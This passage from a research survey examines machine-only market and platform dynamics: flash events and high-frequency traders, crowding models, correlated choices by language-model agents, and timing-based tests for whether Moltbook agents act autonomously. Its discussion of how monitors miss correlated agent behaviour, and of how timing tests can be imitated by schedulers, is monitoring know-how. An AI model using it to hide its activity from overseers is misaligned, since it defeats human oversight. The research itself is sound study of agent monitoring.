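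Golub and colleagues report some evidence of such responses. In 38% of their events, the trades never hit the prices shown in the public data feed. They infer that traders had cancelled the orders at those prices before the feed could report it. Even an event with a single sender may therefore involve several machines, one buying and others withdrawing their offers. A record of trade sizes omits these withdrawals.

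### Traders' conduct during the events

A few studies have data that identify the type of trader. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, a preliminary draft, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) applied the Nanex rule to 74 stocks in 2008 and 2009. They then used Nasdaq data that mark whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs trade on their own account at very high speed. They found 510 events with a median length of 60 milliseconds, and some lasted less than one millisecond. On average, the 26 firms took part in about 62% of the Nasdaq trades during an event.

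The corresponding average for all 1.5-second intervals was 18%, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. At least half of those intervals had no trades on Nasdaq, and the average appears to count them as zero, so leaving them out would at least double it. The other 38% of trades during events were not necessarily made by humans, because the label excludes large banks that run fast trading programs alongside other business.

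Whether the fast firms worsened the price moves depended on the measure. They traded in the direction of the move during extreme 1.5-second intervals, which would worsen it, but a regression suggested that on average they cut back on aggressive trading. The published version, *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025), identifies events by a new method based on sequences of ticks. It finds no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger the events, but finds that they worsen them once under way. It also warns that this conclusion depends heavily on how a researcher identifies the events.

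In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used the same Nasdaq data but reached a more favourable conclusion about high-frequency traders. On average, these traders absorbed the orders that others were rushing to fill, and there was little sign that they caused the extreme moves. When several stocks moved sharply together, however, they took more liquidity than they supplied. The study examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second intervals. Desagre and colleagues object in their 2019 draft that a price can crash and recover within such an interval, so the recorded change may understate the crash, and the trading data may combine what the traders did during the fall and the recovery.

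Simultaneous events are rare in the ultrafast data. Braun and colleagues found that about 9% of the seconds with any event had more than one. At 10:35:01 on December 10, 2008, eight crashes occurred, all in energy companies and spread over several exchanges. One sweep through one order book cannot explain this, but programs reacting to each other's prices could, as could a single trader selling the whole sector at once.

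The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can match orders to firms by name. Its researchers Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) studied 40 sharp price moves from 2014 and 2015 in *How do participants behave during Flash events?*. Ten of these moves reached their peak or trough in under a second. The firms pushing prices hardest were mostly large investment banks, which did 74% of the trading during the events. High-frequency traders did 21%. They traded against the move at first but later joined it. In the sub-second events, they cancelled their best-priced orders and put them back once the pressure had eased, behaviour that Henrichs and colleagues could only infer.

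Aquilina and colleagues' British sample, unlike Johnson's, leaves out any event that affected only one exchange, partly to avoid cases where a single large order moves the price and nobody else gets involved. The sample therefore can't show how common such events are, though Golub and Braun consider them typical. Aquilina and colleagues also couldn't separate the banks' own programs from orders the banks carried out for clients, so some of the heaviest selling may have resulted from a person's decision. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* reaches a harsher conclusion about the fast firms, that they consume liquidity when it is most needed while slower traders provide it, but it covers flash crashes in general, which can last many minutes.

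### What moves the count

An alarm for machine-only activity based on the number of ultrafast events would mostly go off when markets were under stress. In the 2019 draft by Desagre and colleagues, 62% of the events in the two years studied fell in the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Over half occurred in the first or last half hour of the trading day.

The busiest day that Henrichs and colleagues found was January 28, 2021, with 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines. That was during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares as prices rose. Small investors encouraging one another online had driven up several stocks that week. Programs certainly handled most of the orders, but the surge in demand came from people. American Airlines' events that day made up 30% of the year's total and nearly half of the increase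 over 2014.

Event sizes are still useful for finding moments to examine. In an ultrafast event, a price moves a long way before any person could intervene, so the timescale is machine-only in the sense of speed. A fairer comparison of sizes, using equal numbers of events at each duration and shares of similar price and liquidity, might also show that the shortest events form a separate class. To establish that machines caused one another's actions, an analyst would need the sequence of orders and cancellations, preferably with the senders identified.

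Johnson took a small step in that direction in 2017, when he was still describing the sub-second market as all-machine. For half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor, he compared the time of each trade with the time the wider market learned of it. Delayed reports arrived in three bunches. The price changed its behavior a few milliseconds after each bunch, and collapsed after the third. He suggests that programs relying on the slower feed reacted to each bunch as if it were a burst of activity. This is a single example chosen for illustration, and Johnson says the cost of such fine-grained data has kept most academic work on timescales of minutes or longer.

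## Why similar machines produce large swings

A small trigger can produce a large price move if many programs respond to it the same way at once. Johnson and colleagues used this idea to explain the ultrafast events. Their model is a version of the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less crowded side win. In a market, the options are buying and selling, and a buyer gets a better price when most others want to sell.

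### Crowds and anticrowds

Each of N agents sees the same record of the last m price moves, written as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. If m is 3, there are eight possible records, from 000 to 111. A strategy is a table that assigns buy or sell to each record. Every agent draws a few strategies at random at the start and keeps them. After each step, it adds a point to each strategy that would have won, subtracts one from each of the others, and then acts on the one with the highest score. In the market version, an agent sits out if none of its strategies has done well recently.

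Eight records with two possible answers each allow 256 different strategies, but many of these are nearly the same. Hart and Johnson (2018), in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, explain that a subset of 2^(m+1) strategies, here 16, reproduces the main behaviour of the game. Any two strategies in the subset either disagree on every record or agree on exactly half of them. The ratio

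η = 2^(m+1)/N

is therefore roughly the number of distinct strategies per agent. When η is well above 1, most agents have a strategy to themselves. When it falls below 1, there are more agents than strategies, so some have to share. This crowding makes agents with the same strategy trade like one large trader for as long as they stick with it, although none of them is copying another.

A crowd moves the price less if other agents use the exact opposite strategy. Whenever the crowd buys, this "anticrowd" sells, so only the difference in their numbers affects the price. To find the variance of net demand (buyers minus sellers), Hart and Johnson square this difference for each pair of opposite strategies and add up the results.

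With 100 agents, two strategies each and m = 3, about 12 agents drew the top-scoring strategy at least once, and all of them use it. An agent uses the worst strategy only if it drew it twice, which on average happens to fewer than one agent. The largest group therefore has almost no agents opposing it. Adding the contributions of all eight pairs of opposing strategies gives a standard deviation σ of 20.4.

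Writing S for 2^(m+1), the formulas for two strategies per agent are

- for η < 1, σ between N√(1 − 1/S²)/√(3S) and √2 times that value
- for η > 1, σ ≈ √(N(1 − N/S))

The upper value in the first line assumes, as in the example, that the opposite of the most popular strategy is the least popular one. The lower value assumes that the opposite could be anywhere in the ranking. In the second line, each agent has its own strategy and adds 1 to the variance unless another agent uses the opposite one, which happens with probability N/S.

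| Agents | σ at m = 3 (16 strategies) | σ at m = 9 (1,024 strategies) | σ if all flip coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.4 to 20.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 28.8 to 40.7 | 12.7 | 14.1 |

Doubling the number of agents doubles the swings in the crowded market and raises them by only about a third in the other.

The formulas are approximations that assume nearly all agents trade at every step, and Hart and Johnson warn that they are limiting cases rather than strict bounds. The swings also don't grow steadily as η falls. In simulations with 101 agents, they were smallest at an m of about 5 or 6, where crowds and anticrowds were similar in size and largely cancelled each other out. By the lower formula, swings exceed those of coin-flippers only when η is below about one third, so a market can be crowded in the model's sense and still have smaller swings than a market of coin-flippers.

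The model can also produce a crash without any news. Suppose many of the best-scoring strategies output "sell" after three falls in a row. The selling causes another fall, so the record is still 000, and the agents sell again until those strategies have lost enough points. If each step takes 2 milliseconds, the time Johnson and colleagues suggest the market needs to update, ten falls would take 20 milliseconds.

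### From short memories to shared models

Johnson and colleagues place the sub-second market in the crowded case because very fast algorithms have to be simple and can use little price history, which makes m small. Over longer periods, algorithms can use more past price moves, and people add variety by overriding their programs. This explanation is plausible, but they measured neither m nor N. If only ten programs are trading a stock in a given half second and m is 3, then η is 1.6 and there is no crowding. The matching ratios above 1 in currency trading are more direct, though ambiguous, evidence that algorithms resemble one another.

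Language-model agents don't fit the assumption. They take seconds or minutes to act and can read thousands of words of history, so they have an enormous number of possible strategies. But crowding depends on how many distinct strategies the agents actually use. Many agents share a base model, the trained language model underneath their instructions and tools. Suppose a thousand hospitals have purchasing agents built on three base models. If one of those models tends to treat a rumour of a glove shortage as a reason to order early, hundreds of hospitals may place large orders on the same morning.

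Experiments suggest that copies of a model have difficulty acting differently from one another, even when they are rewarded for it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people in games that reward players either for matching or for diverging. The models were better than people at matching but worse at diverging. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, narrowed the gap in diverging but did not close it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) cites the size of that gap: when the game rewarded divergence, two copies of a model made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), knowing that the other player was a copy helped models when they needed to match. It could hurt when they needed to take different roles, because it didn't determine which copy should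 take which role.

This resemblance is different from herding, where people ignore their own information and follow the crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding test first used on financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Chains of copying appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. But private information differs between players, which helps keep their choices different. Agents that share a base model and read the same news can all do the same thing without copying each other.

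### Games over a scarce resource

Chong and colleagues had language models play the minority game. Eleven agents saw the last three results and their own recent choices and scores, then picked a side without communicating. Some used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A win was worth +1 and a loss −1. A single Pro agent averaged 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six averaged 0.33 points per round less than the Flash-Lite agents.

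The choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in these mixed groups, while those of the Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated. Six out of eleven is a majority, so six agents that move together lose whichever side they pick. If agents choose the two sides about equally often and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the net vote is

σ² = N[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

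Eleven Flash-Lite agents had a variance of 1.00 × N, the same as coin-flippers. Eleven Pro agents, with a correlation of 0.16, had a variance of 2.59 × N. With a record length of m = 3 and N = 11, η is about 1.45, and the crowding model's formula for that case predicts a variance of only 0.31 × N. The Pro agents behaved as if they had far fewer than 16 strategies between them.

This was a small pilot with one prompt and at most three runs of each set-up. Chong and colleagues also tried to make the agents act less alike by giving each one a private random number every round. The correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but it hardly changed with three. Few choices seemed to follow the number.

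In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the scarcity of the resource by having seven agents compete for C units, with C ranging from 1 to 6. In each round, an agent either tried to take a unit or held back, and the system overloaded if more than C agents tried. The agents used small, old language models to predict the next level of demand from a list of recent ones, and outside code turned each prediction into a probability of trying. Johnson compared five populations, which differed in whether the models were identical, whether the agents learned from results, and whether they formed groups with similar agents.

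When there were units for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. When there were more, the varied populations that learned did best and almost never overloaded it. The change also came near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes this to the agents splitting into blocs, typically two opposing blocs of three and one agent on its own. All three agents in a bloc can take a unit at once if there are four units, but not if there are two.

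The experiment only weakly supports Johnson's conclusion that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software. It better supports built-in randomness. Agents in the simplest population decided by independent coin flips, with the probability of trying set in advance to C/N, while identical models that learned from results did worst under scarcity. With one unit and seven agents, independent flips would overload the system in 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the most sophisticated population.

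Frequent overloads don't prove that agents are crowding, though. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in a similar game. With four agents and two units, large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and small ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips. The personalities assigned in the prompts also varied between runs and had a big effect. Three agents told to be optimistic overloaded a single unit in 89% of rounds, about as often as three agents would if each independently tried to use it four times out of five.

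### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents, all running the same model (GPT-5.4 mini), a daily choice between two identical roads. A road used by a share x of the drivers took 20 + 80x minutes, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone.

With no traffic report, the agents knew only how their own recent trips had gone. Almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before cut the average to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents now used the same road day after day, even though any one of them could have saved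 around 69 minutes by switching alone.

These two failures would look different to a monitor. Without a report, traffic on each road swung wildly from day to day. With the warning, only 7% of agents changed roads on a typical day, so a monitor that measures swings would have missed the problem. Correlations can miss it too, because an agent that always makes the same choice has no variation to correlate. The distance from an even split reveals both failures, but only because the roads are identical, and in most real systems nobody knows the right split.

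People handled the warning much better. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the warning or plain travel times. Some people usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the session. When given the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

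In mixed groups of 20, the people formed an anticrowd by taking the road the agents avoided. With five or ten agents, trips averaged about 61 or 62 minutes, almost as good as an even split. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to balance them, and the group average rose to 71 minutes. Agents averaged 80 minutes and people 44. A system can therefore seem healthy while its agents are highly correlated, as long as enough people offset them.

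The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the tip more when warned, but their trips lengthened by only 3 to 5 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues let the GPT model reason before answering, its average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

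### Correlation across companies

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different companies also act alike. Seven models traded in 64 scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analyst views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading explained by that gap, then calculated the correlation of what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

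The correlation was higher for pairs that scored better on general tests of ability, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. If that is right, buying agents from several suppliers would not prevent crowding, but the evidence on suppliers is thin. The seven models came from a list with two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a company, and no pair consisted of two copies of one model. Each model also appears in six pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Finally, two models that both follow price trends would be correlated in this test even if their training had nothing in common, because they saw the same trends.

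Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew. The effect reversed when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors were then five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. Correlated choices can therefore help a market when the shared information is good.

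### Swings that grow with the population

The most distinctive measurable sign of crowding is how the swings change with the number of agents. If agents act independently, doubling their number multiplies σ by about 1.41. If they are correlated, the factor approaches 2 as the population grows. With a correlation of just 0.02, going from 10 agents to 20 multiplies σ by 1.53, which is hard to tell from 1.41 in a short experiment. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies it by 1.98. A correlation too weak to notice in an eleven-agent pilot could therefore cause most of the swings on a large platform. Ross and colleagues make the same point about averages, where adding agents reduces independent errors but not shared ones, but they have not tested it by increasing the population.

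To use this sign, an analyst needs to know how many agents are active and what each one chose. A platform's operator may know this. The number of agents should also vary for reasons unrelated to the swings. If news attracts more agents and also moves the price, the swings will grow with N even if the agents have nothing in common.

Agents on different base models can still make correlated choices if they share information or limits. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, agents started with the same amounts of cash and stock, so they tended to hit their limits at about the same time. An operator could separate the effect of shared information from that of a shared base model by giving the same information to agents on different models, and different information to agents on the same model. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents agreed almost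 completely on the first day, but whether they continued to agree depended on the market's institutions rather than on the mix of models.

Even a clean measurement would only show that agents resemble one another. The drivers in the two-road game never communicated, and much of their alignment came from an outside broadcast. People can crowd in the same way, as small investors did in January 2021, so large swings alone don't indicate a machine-only regime.

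Evidence on how language models affect market stability is also mixed. *Machine Spirits* (2026) notes that language models produced fewer bubbles than people did in earlier experiments, but suggests that this may reflect the narrow range of agents tested. Finance has standard measures of whether traders trade in the same direction more often than chance would predict. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, found no study that had applied these measures to live trading by such agents.

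## Regularity in the timing of a single account

Measuring crowding requires data on many agents. The timing of one account's posts is much easier to get, because most platforms show the time next to every post. Researchers were using these timestamps to find automated Twitter accounts long before AI agents existed. In 2026, Ning Li of Tsinghua University used post timing to work out which agents on Moltbook people were directing.

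### Clocks and people on Twitter

In 2011, Chao Zhang and Vern Paxson proposed a test for automation that uses only timestamps. According to *Broker Bots* (2014), they reasoned that automated activity usually starts from a job scheduler, which runs tasks at set times or intervals. People rarely watch the clock when they tweet, so over a long record, a person's tweets should fall about equally often in every minute of the hour and every second of the minute. The test compares an account's posts with that even spread, as described in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018).

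A chi-squared statistic can measure how unevenly an account's posts are spread across the hour. If an account has 120 posts and the hour is divided into twelve five-minute bins, an even spread puts 10 posts in each bin. The statistic is the sum, over all bins, of the squared difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count. For a person it should be around 11, with only a 5% chance of exceeding 19.7. A script that posts on every hour and half hour puts 60 posts in each of two bins and scores 600. A script that posts every seven minutes scores 0, because its posts fall on every minute of the hour equally often. Because a person's posts would not be that evenly spread, *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) looks for both very uneven and very uniform timing.

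The result depends on the bins. With two half-hour bins, the half-hourly script would look ordinary. Other researchers measure the gaps between posts instead. *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots* (2021) uses entropy, a measure of disorder that is zero when all the gaps are the same.

The coefficient of variation is a simpler measure: the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. It is 0 for an account that posts at exactly equal intervals and about 1 for an account that posts at random times with a constant average rate. Bursts of posts separated by long pauses push it higher.

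People tend to act in bursts. Tavares and Faisal (2013), whose abstract appears in Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act*, found that the long gaps between a person's tweets follow a power law, with a different pattern for automated and professionally managed accounts. Sleep may not be the main cause of long gaps. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) found that burstiness in records of human activity hardly changed when measured using only the hours from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. People who acted in bursts were also much burstier during the COVID-19 pandemic than afterwards, so a change in an account's timing need not mean that somebody or something else has taken it over.

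Timing tests also need a long enough record. *Broker Bots* detected the difference between bots and people over a week of tweets, but not in the hours or days around a single news event.

### Moltbook and its heartbeat

Moltbook, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are there to watch. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reports that Meta bought it in March and that by May it had over 200,000 agents with verified human owners and about 2 million posts.

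Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat wakes them at set intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains how this brings them to the forum Moltbook. The owner installs a text file that tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. The agent then regularly downloads a list of steps from Moltbook's server and follows them without needing a person to act. It checks the feed and may comment or post.

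However, an owner can still tell an agent to post at any moment. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also describes a security hole that let people post directly under any agent's name. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were operating the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that ordinary scripts could also post through agent accounts. An account on Moltbook might therefore be an agent following its heartbeat, an agent following a person's orders, a person, or a simple program.

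### Li's test

Li assumed that agents following their heartbeat would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals less regular. For each account with at least five posts, he calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts. He left out comments, because an agent can respond at once when another account mentions it, and he discarded gaps of under a second as duplicate submissions.

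Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% were above 1.0, which he took as a sign of human influence, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of Moltbook's authors had posted fewer than five times.

An agent can follow its heartbeat perfectly and still not score below the lower threshold of 0.5, because it need not post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, regardless of what it did before, the coefficient is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only when p is greater than 0.75.

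Some irregular accounts fall below 0.5 by chance. If a person posts five times at random moments, the four gaps give a coefficient below 0.5 in about 13% to 20% of cases, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation one uses. With ten posts, the chance drops to 3% or less. In a smaller sample of Moltbook posts collected for *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), 431 of the 579 accounts with more than five posts had ten or fewer. If short histories were as common in Li's data, chance could account for a good part of the 15.3%.

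The accounts below 0.5 also posted more often than the heartbeat would allow at one post per cycle. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, which would mean at most six posts a day, but the median for these accounts was 11.3 posts a day. Many of them must have followed a different schedule or posted steadily for only a short time.

The results also depended on the observation window. In three-day windows, the share of regular accounts was 9.2% just before a shutdown of the platform, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% a few days later. Extending the whole study from ten days to fourteen lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points because some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be, but an influx of new accounts, many of them regular, raised it by 4.6 points.

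Li used the test to argue that people were behind the themes that had made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion. He looked for the first account to raise each of six themes. Three of these accounts had coefficients above 1, one had 0.88, and he could not classify the other two from their timing. But there is about an even chance that four accounts picked at random from all those Li classified would also all be at 0.5 or above, so this is weak evidence about where the themes came from.

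### The shutdown

Li checked the timing test against other possible signs of human involvement. Timing was not associated with promotional language and similar features of the posts, or with the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li concludes that these signals capture different aspects of human influence, but the lack of association could also mean that timing does not measure human influence at all.

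The main validation therefore came from a security breach, after which Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset agents' login tokens before returning. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had coefficients above 1, compared with 36.9% overall. (Li elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%.) Li infers that agents operated by people came back first, because the agents that posted regularly had to wait for their owners to notice the outage.

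Another passage of the paper gives nearly the opposite explanation. According to that passage, the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% after the restart because heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before people returned. The two explanations conflict even if the first six hours differed from the following days. If the reset applied to every agent, a person had to reconnect each one. An agent's early return would then show that its owner was paying attention, whether or not the owner usually told it what to post.

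The outage may also have produced the result by itself. If an agent posts every four hours for four days before a 44-hour outage and seven days after it, the outage gap alone raises its coefficient from 0 to 1.05, enough for Li to class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under a second, but not the gap the outage left. Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown would have that gap, while new accounts would not. Returning accounts were probably common in the first few hours, so one would expect a high share of irregular accounts even if people and heartbeats had reconnected equally fast.

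Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. In the methods section, Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is almost 68 hours. If it started a day later, it lasted about 44 hours. But Li's own data include 101 comments from one group of accounts on February 2, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around February 1 and 2. Either the platform was never completely offline or some of the dates are wrong.

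### Irregular machines

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed Moltbook for 40 days and calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting or commenting near the end. Ninety-nine of them had a coefficient of 0.7 or higher, which the researchers counted as irregular. They conclude that the accounts were automated, although Li's reasoning would suggest widespread human prompting. The gaps between these accounts' actions lasted less than a second in 26.1% of cases, and the busiest account had 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

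The two papers conflict because the coefficient measures how much the gaps vary, not how short they are. A script that posts ten times at one-minute intervals, waits 600 minutes and repeats has nine gaps of 1 minute and one of 600 in each cycle. The mean is 60.9 minutes and the standard deviation about 180, so the coefficient is 2.95. Li's test would put this script in its most irregular class, which he calls "strongly suggestive of human prompting".

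Other fully automatic schedules can do the same:

| Invented schedule, with no person involved | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| One post every 4 hours | 0 |
| Wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 |
| One post every 4 hours, interrupted by the 44-hour outage | 1.05 |
| One post every 4 hours for eight days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.20 |
| One post every 30 minutes for 16 hours, then 8 hours off | 1.77 |
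| Ten posts a minute apart, then a 600-minute pause | 2.95 |

The fourth schedule matters because the papers give different periods for the heartbeat. Li reports four hours or more, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report 30 minutes. Moltbook changed its instructions from the longer period to the shorter one on February 5, in the middle of Li's study, so an agent that followed both versions exactly could end up above 1. The fifth schedule could come from an agent on a laptop that its owner closes every night.

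Li's test can also classify an account as autonomous when a person prompts every post. Suppose an owner prompts an agent to post once every evening, at a random time between eight and ten. The gaps are all close to 24 hours, and the coefficient is about 0.03, so the test would classify the account as very regular and therefore autonomous.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, replied to Li. She accepts that posting exactly on the hour or half hour, day and night for a week, is good evidence of automation. Irregular timing, however, does not prove that a person is involved. An agent may act outside its heartbeat because another account mentions it, because it is retrying after the platform limited its requests, or because its owner has run out of paid tokens.

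Lewis illustrates this with three agents that posted in bursts. One, eudaemon_0, wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than a second. It once submitted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart. Another, void_watcher, made 32 of its 34 contributions within about eight hours. It answered three comments, each about three minutes old, with three different replies in just over a second. Nobody could have written those replies before the comments appeared or typed them that quickly afterwards.

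Very short gaps between messages are good evidence that software submitted them, but weaker evidence about what prompted it to do so. The owner of void_watcher could have seen the three comments and told the agent to answer them, and the timestamps would look the same.

For comments, Li relied on short gaps. One account posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds, and another most often waited exactly three seconds. He treated such patterns as signs of scripts. Among the posts, though, he found 118 copies of the same message promising "Karma for Karma", all from accounts in his most irregular class, and counted them as human-influenced. Somebody may well have started a script to post them, which would be human influence in a much weaker sense than a person prompting each post. The coefficient cannot distinguish between the two.

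A further test by Zerhoudi and colleagues deserves less weight. They pooled 545,833 gaps from the 100 accounts, found that these did not fit the exponential distribution expected if each account acted at random moments, and took this as evidence of batch processing. But pooled gaps from accounts with different average rates would not fit that distribution even if every account acted at random. Human activity would not fit it either, because people act in bursts.

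### Daily rhythms

People sleep, so the hours when an account is active are a separate clue. In the Twitter study by Tavares and Faisal, personal accounts grew more active during the day and peaked at 9 p.m., while managed accounts tweeted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. An agent that follows its heartbeat around the clock should have no such daily pattern.

Posting on Moltbook follows a daily cycle. Price and colleagues found that six hours of the day accounted for more than half of all posts. The busiest two hours were 15:00 to 17:00 UTC, which is late morning in New York.

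This could mean that many owners prompt their agents during the day, that they start new agents then, or that the agents run on computers that are off at night. Price and colleagues say that public traces cannot establish whether a person, an agent or a script operates an account.

The totals might not even reflect a daily rhythm, because they combine twelve days and one large burst could make an hour look busy. 10a Labs found spam campaigns on Moltbook that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute, or roughly 2% of the posts it collected over seventeen days. To establish a daily rhythm, an analyst would need to check that the same hours are busy on most days.

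Over a longer period, daily rhythms could help identify when an agent runs unsupervised. If an owner's prompts always come between 8 a.m. and midnight, an agent's activity at 4 a.m. probably runs without anyone watching. But this requires knowing which actions the owner prompted, and the public record does not contain that information.

### Clocks as triggers

Even a perfect test for heartbeat activity would not detect a machine-only regime, because the immediate trigger for a scheduled post is a clock. An agent that posts every four hours would post at noon regardless of what other agents did that morning. Other agents may still influence what it writes, since it reads the feed first, but this influence can't be detected from its timing.

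Agents that react to one another should act at less regular intervals. If one agent replies whenever another mentions it, the gaps between its replies depend on how often it is mentioned. A low coefficient therefore selects accounts whose timing depends least on other machines. Li also left out comments, which removed most of the activity in which such exchanges would appear. Detecting reactions requires comparing the timing of different accounts.

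Timing is also easy to imitate. A person can write posts in advance and have a scheduler publish them at regular intervals. Li argues that a heartbeat is hard to fake because keeping to a four-hour schedule over dozens of posts takes sustained effort. That is true for someone who posts by hand, but Li acknowledges that sophisticated operators might schedule their prompts. Automated accounts can also copy the timing of human users. According to Lantern, which summarises a 2013 paper on political spam, campaigns in Russia and Mexico posted most at the hours when ordinary users were most active. Their tweets still clustered at 5 minutes past the hour in Russia and 15 minutes past in Mexico, so checking the minutes could detect campaigns that a test of hours missed. An operator who knew about both tests could vary the minutes as well.

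Estimating the error rates better would require accounts whose operation is known, which Li says he lacked. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A scheduler woke each agent about 400 times, or once every 25 minutes on average. They studied the agents' style and choice of topics rather than their timing. Repeating this set-up while people prompt some of the agents by hand and keep a log would show how often a threshold of 0.5 or 1.0 classifies an account correctly.

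## Response times and chains of triggered events

The simplest way to compare the timing of different accounts is to measure the delay between one account's action and another's apparent response. If many delays cluster far below human reaction time, machines are probably answering. The Hawkes process, a statistical model, estimates how many further events each event triggers, and therefore how far a chain of reactions runs before it ends.

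### Responses within milliseconds

In *Low-latency trading*, Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) measured how fast traders on the US exchange Nasdaq responded to market events, such as a change in the best price. The response time includes learning about the event, responding to it, and the exchange acting on the response. In October 2007 and June 2008, the fastest traders needed 2 to 3 milliseconds, while a chess grandmaster needs more than 200 times as long to notice checkmate.

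Some messages follow others within milliseconds by chance. The median stock in the 2007 sample had roughly 53,000 messages a day (order submissions, cancellations and executions), or a little over two per second. If messages arrived independently at a constant rate, about 0.7% would come within 3 milliseconds of the previous one. In a burst of 100 messages per second, 26% would. An analyst therefore has to look for more short delays than chance would produce at that level of activity.

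Messages can also arrive close together because programs act on a schedule. If a hundred programs all act at the start of each second, their messages arrive milliseconds apart even though none of them is responding to another. An earlier draft of *Low-Latency Trading* distinguishes traders who respond to events within 2 to 3 milliseconds from others who seem to follow the clock, for example by accessing the market every second. The published paper attributes such periodic activity to the algorithms that split up large orders for investors.

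Public order data don't include traders' identities, so Hasbrouck and Saar looked for long runs of linked submissions, cancellations and executions that seemed to belong to one program's strategy. The amount of this activity correlated strongly with trading by firms that Nasdaq had separately labelled as high-frequency traders. This suggests that a monitor could use a proxy where labels are missing, if it can first test the proxy on labelled data. Hasbrouck and Saar caution that their proxy may also pick up other algorithms.

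### Common signals and trading races

Two machines can act within milliseconds of each other because both respond to the same signal. According to *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated?*, trading becomes ten times as intense in the quarter-second after macroeconomic news comes out. Most of that extra trading must be automated, but the news set it off, so it isn't evidence of a feedback loop between machines.

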